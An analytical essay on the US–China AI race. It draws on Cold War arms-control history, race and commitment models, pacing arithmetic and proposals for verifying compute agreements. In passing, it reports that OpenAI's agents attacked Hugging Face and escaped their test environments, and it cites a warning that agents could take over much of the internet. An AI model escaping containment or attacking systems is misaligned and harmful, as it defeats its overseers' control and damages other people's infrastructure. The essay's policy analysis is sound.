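Bessent had reason to be alarmed, because Kimi K3 had come out in July. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1 was unusually close to the frontier when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. But people seem to notice a strong Chinese release more than the American releases that follow it. For example, ABC News reported Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth place under a headline that said China was closing the gap.

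In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao makes the related point that American beliefs about Chinese theft of AI shape policy whether or not anyone has fully substantiated them. But neither writer shows that the fear is irrational. A government can accept that China is seven months behind and still worry about a secret project, or about the damage if it found out too late that it was wrong.

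### The missile gap

Americans misjudged Soviet strength in much the same way after 1957. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August of that year and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November an advisory committee warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might threaten nearly all of America's bombers by 1959. In August 1958 US intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was capable of having 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The estimate described what Soviet industry could build if the leadership chose to, but politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast. Qian accuses today's commentators of the same mistake.

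American U-2 spy planes found little sign of Soviet long-range missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country when the flights ended in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot one down. That August, the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and later evidence suggests that there were about four. The United States had more missiles than that, so it was ahead.

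Several parties had gained from the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Air Force, whose estimates were the highest, could use it to argue for more missiles of its own. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, got the diplomatic benefit of a missile force he didn't have, until American officials publicly described their own superiority in October 1961.

Nobody has made an error of that size about published AI models, and it would be difficult to make one because anyone can download the leading Chinese models and test them. In 1958, no American could inspect a Soviet missile. Models that a laboratory keeps to itself are easier to misjudge, because satellites can't show what they can do.

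Better measurement also changed policy less in 1961 than one might expect. Kennedy's government knew by that autumn that the Soviet Union was behind, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

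## How a lead affects willingness to accept limits

Two sides that know the size of a lead may still not agree to limits, because the leader wants to keep its advantage and the follower doesn't want its inferiority made permanent. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

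When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing frontier development that September, China's Global Times called the idea an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Parity would ease both objections, but it would also give each side a better chance of winning a race.

### A model of the race

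*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some number µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the losers' enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

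Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting safety therefore pays whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only if it chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. At e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.6 accepts a 40 per cent risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.1 accepts 90 per cent. In this model, near-parity is very dangerous, and a large lead lets the leader be careful.

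The model also gives a surprising result about information. With two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | High enmity (e = 1) | Lower enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know it is weak or has a rival close behind has less reason to take risks. But once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can reduce the danger if enmity is low.

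Governments can't choose to remain ignorant about AI models that anyone can download and test. Secrecy about unreleased models may also do harm that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and never negotiate, while two firms trying to hold back together each need to see whether the other is doing so.

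Governments can change enmity more easily than any other part of the model, but they could raise it as well as lower it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. There is also a little experimental evidence about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A game provides only weak evidence about governments, but the result is consistent with the model, in which a follower's willingness to gamble is a large part of the danger.

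### Powell's commitment problem

The race model does not include treaties. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why rivals may fail to agree even when both would gain. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division always leaves both better off. But no authority can make states keep their promises, and a large, rapid shift in power can give one of them a reason to break them.

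Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The stronger state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year. The weaker state could offer it 60 a year for ever, and both would do better than by fighting. But the weaker state is growing, and from next year it would have the 70 per cent chance of winning. It could then cut its payment to 24 a year, the most its rival could expect from war. Even if the growing state handed over all 100 this year, the declining state would get only 148 over three years, compared with 168 from fighting now. The temporarily strong state therefore does better by fighting, which Powell describes as locking in a higher payoff while it still can.

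For AI, the nearest equivalent of fighting is to keep racing and withholding chips. Each side's promise to accept limits is least reliable when that side is strong. China could promise to stop once it has caught up, but by then the United States would have lost the advantage that might have made China keep the promise. If China stopped while seven months behind, it would have to trust the United States not to use its better models to pull further ahead.

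Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain that reduces this problem. The follower gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The follower can still resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. A promise of money alone would be less credible. However, they find that when the rewards of winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a leader has little reason to make concessions to a distant follower, and a close follower has too good a chance of winning to accept them.

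### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control uranium mines, enrichment plants and the more dangerous reactors everywhere. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

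The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with all states first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones within three months, and controls to follow. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked it.

The case fits Powell's argument well. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its bomb project and then relied on the United States to give up its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed first and relied on a closed country not to build any. The case fits less well with the simple idea that countries in the lead refuse limits, since the United States was ahead and made the offer. But the terms let it keep its advantage until the last stage.

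The American monopoly was one of several obstacles. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies were supplying American designs. He also had reasons unrelated to the bomb to keep foreign inspectors out. Because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN, losing the veto would have worried him however many weapons either country had. Historians still disagree about whether more generous terms could have succeeded, but his commitment to the bomb makes it doubtful.

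### SALT and rough parity

The history of SALT allows a better comparison because the same two governments considered a similar proposal when the balance of strength between them was different. In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, which rejected the offer. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in land-based missiles by the time formal talks opened in November 1969, and it accepted a freeze in 1972.

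SALT I let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, but the United States had more bombers and roughly twice as many long-range warheads. It led in warheads because it had begun putting several on each missile. Each government could therefore tell its critics that it was ahead in something. Even so, the US Senate soon demanded that any future treaty set American limits no lower than Soviet ones.

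Parity was probably necessary for a freeze on launchers, but it doesn't explain the agreement by itself, because several other things had changed since 1964. Both countries had satellites that could count launchers without inspectors on the ground. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, which gave Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington. Both sides also wanted to avoid the cost of large missile defences.

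A country that is behind can also accept limits that don't keep it behind. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles in August 1963, when it agreed with the United States and Britain to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It could still test underground and build as many missiles as it wanted. China might likewise find it easier to accept an agreement on a particular dangerous AI practice than a limit on AI capability.

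SALT is a less hopeful precedent in another respect. By 1972 each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, so one more missile added little to its security. Frontier AI has no known point at which further improvement stops mattering. A government that believes a few months' lead could become a lasting advantage has much more to lose from accepting equality than either side did in 1972.

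### The lead as a budget

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) treats a lead as time the leader can spend on safety. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In his view, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not propose halting training.

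Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace with government support, and finally democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he says that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow will pull ahead.

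Simple arithmetic shows how far such a budget goes. Let L be the lead in months, f the leader's speed as a fraction of normal and g the follower's. After t months, the leader has made f × t months of normal progress and the follower g × t, so the lead lasts

t = L / (g − f)

if the follower is moving faster. If it isn't, the lead never runs out. At speed f, the leader takes longer to reach each new level, and by the time its lead is gone it has gained (1 − f) × t months for safety work. With L = 7, Epoch's average, the results are:

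| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead lasts | Extra time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete halt) | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 28 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |

If the follower keeps its normal speed, the extra time gained by slowing equals the lead, however gently the leader slows. A seven-month lead therefore gives less than the year or two that Amodei wants. If the leader goes at half speed, gaining an extra year requires the follower to slow to about 79% of its normal speed, and gaining two years requires about 65%. Unless China slows that much anyway, the United States would have to widen its lead first or get China to agree to slow down.

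### Followers with less to copy

ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that Chinese companies would slow down if American companies did, even without an agreement, because much of their progress comes from following the American companies. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and estimates that without it the lag would roughly double to 13 or 14 months. In the arithmetic above, this means g falls when f falls, so the United States could regulate its own companies and lose less of its lead than most people expect.

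Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives this idea a mathematical form. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying, and copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If copying supplies a share k of the follower's progress when the leader slows down, its later speed is

g = (1 − k) + k × (remaining lead / original lead)

With a seven-month lead and the leader at half speed, how long the lead lasts depends heavily on k, the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. If copying supplies none of it, the lead lasts 14 months, as before. If copying supplies a fifth, the lead lasts about 18 months. At a half, the lead keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and about 2.6 months of it remain after 14 months. At four-fifths, the lead levels off at about 2.6 months.

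Nobody has measured k. Gan's main example puts it at 81 per cent, but he worked backwards to that figure from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before its rival caught up, so the example can't confirm that judgement. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation halves China's lag, but this doesn't directly give the share of China's present speed that comes from copying.

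ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In one, the government restricts research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the companies keep growing. The delay would give hospitals and banks more time to prepare, but it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environments.

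Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a separate reason to think the United States has room to slow down. He thinks its main advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, and that this lead would take years to overcome. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that relationship holds, a company could give up three-quarters of its research compute and lose only about half its speed. Even if China caught up, American companies could speed up again, and the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. He adds that rushing can also cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

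### Objections to slowing alone

The Chinese companies could keep learning for a while from American models already on the market and from published methods they had not yet tried. Their progress would therefore slow gradually, and the American lead would shrink most in the first months.

The benefit of less copying also shouldn't be counted twice. If better protection against distillation had already stopped most copying, a later American slowdown would do little to slow China further, although the lead would be longer to begin with. A 13.5-month lead would last 27 months with the leader at half speed and the follower at full speed, almost the same as in the earlier case with a seven-month lead and a slower follower. Stopping the copying first is therefore an alternative to relying on the follower to slow.

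Compute ratios could also change. Parrack suggests that China might pool its companies' compute while the United States can't. By his figures, four equal Chinese companies working together would have slightly more compute than one leading American company. He also considers that export controls might fail, which would reduce the American advantage just as the United States was relying on it.

The most serious objection is that AI may accelerate AI research, so the amount of progress made in a month would no longer be fixed. A follower whose models have become good at research could move faster than today's normal speed. In the table's last row, the follower doubles its speed while the leader stays at half speed, and a seven-month lead lasts less than five months. According to ChinaTalk, the skill that could make this possible is programming, where China lags least.

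In Gan's model, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Near the end, even a short delay for the leader could let the follower catch up at a very dangerous stage. In some of his simulations, domestic rules that slow the leader late in this period reduce the risk from the leader's own models but raise the risk for the world.

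This is an argument for slowing early, when a month of delay loses less ground. Acceleration also requires a lot of compute, which China lacks, to run AI researchers and their experiments. But if the leader's own models will accelerate research, holding them back gives up the growing lead that full speed would bring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei nevertheless proposes legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

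It makes sense for a leading country that wants more time to ask for restraint while trying to preserve its advantage. But if the United States did this, China would have much the same reason for suspicion that the Soviet Union had in 1946. China might still join an agreement if it feared losing control of AI more than falling behind.

A mutual pause could last longer than a unilateral one because the leader would keep its lead. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for 12 months and 27 per cent if both do. The leader can't safely pause alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces the probability to 7 per cent. These figures illustrate the example's assumptions and aren't forecasts. One assumption is that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If each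 programme instead remains dangerous until it finishes, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

Parity makes such a pause fairer but also makes cheating more dangerous. Gan finds that a follower six months behind with little compute of its own would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, while one with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. The leader would then have less time to discover a breach and respond, and deterring a breach would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

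## How compliance with limits could be checked

A country that accepts a limit needs to discover cheating early enough to respond. American and Soviet negotiators took decades to work out how to do this for nuclear weapons, and most proposals for checking AI agreements borrow from their methods.

### How inspectors check nuclear agreements

Under the INF Treaty and START I, each government declared how many missiles of each type it had at each site. The other government then compared the declaration with satellite photographs, and under START I it also tracked missile test flights. Both treaties prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

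Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so START I used counting rules that gave each type of missile a fixed number. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, and a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one, although it could carry many bombs. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end, which were covered to hide their design.

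Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, lists five types of INF inspection. Inspectors checked the first declarations, watched the destruction of missiles, confirmed that sites had closed, made short-notice visits and monitored the gates of missile factories continuously. They carried out about 850 inspections in all.

A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the permitted SS-25 missile, which looked very much like the banned SS-20. American inspectors X-rayed missiles leaving the plant to make sure they were SS-25s. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a second method, a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

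The IAEA works more like an auditor. Each state declares its nuclear material, and for each plant the inspectors calculate

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors measure samples, put seals on containers, install cameras and check that the plant's layout matches its declared design. The IAEA calls the approximate amount needed for one bomb a significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of that much within one month if the material is unirradiated and usable in a weapon, because a state could turn it into a bomb in about that time. The goal is three months for spent fuel, because a state would first have to separate the plutonium.

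Accounting can't meet these goals by itself at a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The seals and cameras help make up for this.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. They detected the few known attempts at serious cheating, such as the development of a banned missile, though cheating that nobody discovered would not appear in this record. Weaker systems did worse. When the IAEA concentrated on declared sites, it repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to investigate undeclared sites, and it now follows up tips from national intelligence agencies.

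### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides checking AI agreements into three tasks. Governments have to locate the compute, show that known compute isn't being used for a forbidden training run, and show that the results of model tests are authentic. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders strongly want an agreement, but that a state might still spend billions of dollars to break it.

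Governments could begin the first task with existing methods. Each country would register its AI chips, their owners and their locations. Inspectors would visit the data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips, while cameras watched for removals. If a share f of the chips is missing, the number that inspectors must check to have a probability p of finding at least one gap is

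n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

If 5 per cent of a data centre's declared chips are missing, inspectors need to check 59 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If only 1 per cent are missing, they need to check 299. These numbers are almost the same for a data centre with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, so checking declared chips is fairly easy.

Undeclared chips are the harder problem, as undeclared sites were for the IAEA. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could keep track of new chips. But millions are already in use, and no central register of them exists. The owners of the estimated 400,000 smuggled chips in China have good reason not to declare them, and 400,000 chips would be enough for several frontier projects.

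Chips could also report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the result is only as trustworthy as the protection of that key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state, and they expect better ones to take at least two years to develop.

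### How long a forbidden run would take

The IAEA bases its one-month goal on how quickly a state could make a bomb. For AI, the corresponding figure is how quickly a developer could train a forbidden model:

training time = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, about 13 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the speed assumed earlier for Meta's chips, the smallest forbidden run would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips and about four years on 10,000.

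Inspectors who visited monthly would have four or five chances to discover the larger project before it finished. The smaller project would probably be pointless, since its model would be years out of date. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. In this example, verification would have to limit a cheater to fewer than 1,000 chips, on which the run would take about 40 years.

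But the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier calculation, the time needed to train an equally capable model changes as follows:

| Chips | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 4.4 years |

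After two years, a project with 100,000 chips could start and finish a run between two monthly visits. The run would also be legal, because it would need only about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the limit. The parties would therefore have to lower the limit regularly and inspect more often. Faster chips would shorten runs further.

### Checking what known chips are doing

For the second task, researchers have proposed compute accounting, an AI version of the IAEA's bookkeeping. A data centre's operator records every job its chips run, then has to prove enough of the record to show that the unproven chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

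At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A forbidden run would use about 40 per cent of that, so the operator would have to account for at least 60 per cent of the chips' time to rule one out. The task gets harder as the number of chips grows. In a country with a million chips, a forbidden run would use only 4 per cent of the year's capacity. If Stanford's estimate of 17.1 million H100 equivalents is right, it would use about 0.2 per cent of the capacity of all the world's AI chips. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage of a very large stock can be enough for a violation.

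Inspectors could test the records by repeating part of a job in another data centre and comparing the results. The second data centre would need access to the code and perhaps the weights, so both governments would need to trust it not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Measuring a data centre's power use and network traffic exposes less confidential information, but gives weaker evidence if the operator is trying to deceive inspectors. A more ambitious proposal is to enclose each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that records or restricts what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

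They are also hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights constantly, while chips that answer users' questions send out mostly text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a full set of corrections would be as large as the weights, 810 gigabytes, and would take more than 22 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Meta's training run needed about a million such rounds. The same connection could carry about 2.5 million tokens of text a second, which is probably more than 128 chips could generate.

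This method needs no access to code, and inspectors could use it with existing equipment, cameras and visits. But it hinders some permitted work, such as producing video, and might fail if developers changed how they train models. The parties would also have to decide which data centres are too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips may need monitoring, because training methods are improving and developers are getting better at using several sites together.

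### Checking that test results are authentic

An agreement might instead depend on what a model can do, for example by forbidding the release of any model that passes a certain test of cyberattack skills. One government would then need to know that the other had run the test properly and on the right model.

Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a protected area of the processor that the computer's owner can't read or change. The two governments would agree on the test program, and the chip would run it on the model inside this area. The chip would report the score together with a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters them. If the model in public use had the same fingerprint, the other government would know the score was for that model, without seeing the weights or the answers.

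Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined state. Even a genuine score may be a poor measure of the danger. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, such as neutron counts, and that no comparable measurement shows whether a model will cause harm. CAISI and DeepSeek got very different results for the same model by choosing different benchmarks, so the governments would have to agree on the tests before they could check the scores.

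### Six layers, and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas into six layers. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
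|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Reveals most about how the chips are used | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared job | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat some jobs | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers; unsolved technical problems |
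| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Available now | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Available now | Depends on how well people can lie |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | A country can do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

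If each layer caught half of all violations and the layers were independent, three would miss one violation in eight and all six would miss one in 64. But some layers may fail together. Whistleblowing and interviews, for instance, both depend on employees being willing to talk. The RAND working paper, which has not been formally peer reviewed, acknowledges that a state could probably evade the three technical layers until research has progressed much further.

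Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware methods in April 2026 on a scale with four levels: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. These are the ratings for monitoring:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network data | Deployable now with a cooperative operator, near-term with a deceptive one |
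| Identity checks on people who rent compute | Near-term |
| Power metering | Deployable now for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | In need of research |

The software in the second row identified AI training correctly in 95 per cent of cases, but only in cooperative conditions. Even with that accuracy, most alarms under a treaty could be false. If 10 jobs in 1,000 are forbidden and the software errs 5 per cent of the time on forbidden and permitted jobs alike, it will flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so only about one alarm in six will be real.

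According to Ansari, the methods that a treaty needs most, including counting operations on the chip, are also the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that this feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work had started in April 2026, such chips would become common sometime between late 2031 and 2034. One design would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

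Ansari also argues that governments shouldn't wait for hardware that nobody can tamper with. An IAEA seal doesn't stop a state from opening a container, but it shows inspectors that someone has. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments in a hurry could give inspectors access instead of relying on technology, for instance by letting them read the code that runs on the chips. That would require far more trust than the United States and China now have in each other.

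### Growing compute shortens the warning time

Even if nobody cheats, a pause becomes harder to police over time. Gan calculates how long a follower that secretly resumed development would need to reach a leader that was still pausing. The follower is six months behind, and both countries keep adding compute, doubling their stock every six months. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but a follower that cheats later has more chips to cheat with:

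| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is what follows if the other side catches it in time. If p is the probability of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

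p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which gives p of at least 32 per cent. This is a surprisingly low figure, but it leaves a 68 per cent chance that a country which cheated anyway would succeed. If a government wanted to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, it would need about eight times as much monitoring.

The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring the countries need to keep the probability of detection at 32 per cent. After 24 months, they need about twice as much as at the start. In Gan's example, monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth to them after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but it can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart development after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months.

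These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. He also assumes that even a temporary lead would be valuable. In one of his simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. The finding that growing compute shrinks the window is more robust than the dates. In this model, an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking.

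### Inspection and espionage

More inspection has a drawback that Gan leaves out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much that they endanger the other. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if

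(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other party detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the deal to both parties, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

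Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10, so the temptation is 5. With intelligence gathering alone, τ might be 0.3. The expected loss is then 3.7, which is less than the temptation, so the deal fails. If inspections raise τ to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 8.2 and the deal holds. But the inspecting country also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race, so it has less to lose if the deal collapses. If this reduces S to 6, the expected loss falls to 4.9 and the deal fails again.

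Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to limit its arms without inspections. The agreements that worked best in those years covered large warships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. China faces the same trade-off today and refuses to exchange nuclear data because an enemy would then know where to aim.

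AI could make the trade-off worse. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, not just a design for it. Daley (2026, *Proving the Negative*) adds that one data centre may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. An inspector checking a declared training run there could also learn how fast the country can assemble compute and where its bottlenecks are. Daley compares missile silos with biotechnology, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe (2023, *Dual Use Deception*). Silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI data centres fall in between, because they are large and visible but do mostly civilian work.

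Daley proposes monitoring that reports only whether a country has complied, and that lets the inspected country check what the system collected. Whether this would work against a state is unknown. Even a series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI could later extract more from the stored data. A country that fears this will share less. The other country will then be less certain and ask for more access, which will make the first country more afraid.

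No technical test can determine how much uncertainty about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963, instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments never agreed on inspections, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

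### Baker's case for preparation

Baker, writing in 2023, was more optimistic. He looked at the main obstacles to using AI chips to check compliance with agreements, and argued that preparation could reduce each one to a level governments had already coped with in nuclear arms control.

On secrecy, he points out that nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Revealing the location of a data centre should be no harder. If engineers can build devices that check chips without exposing code or weights, the remaining worry is having foreign inspectors near sensitive work, which states accepted in the nuclear case. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

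Baker also expects the first verification system to be weak. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear plants, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. He therefore recommends starting a limited system early, with powers that governments can extend quickly if they become more worried.

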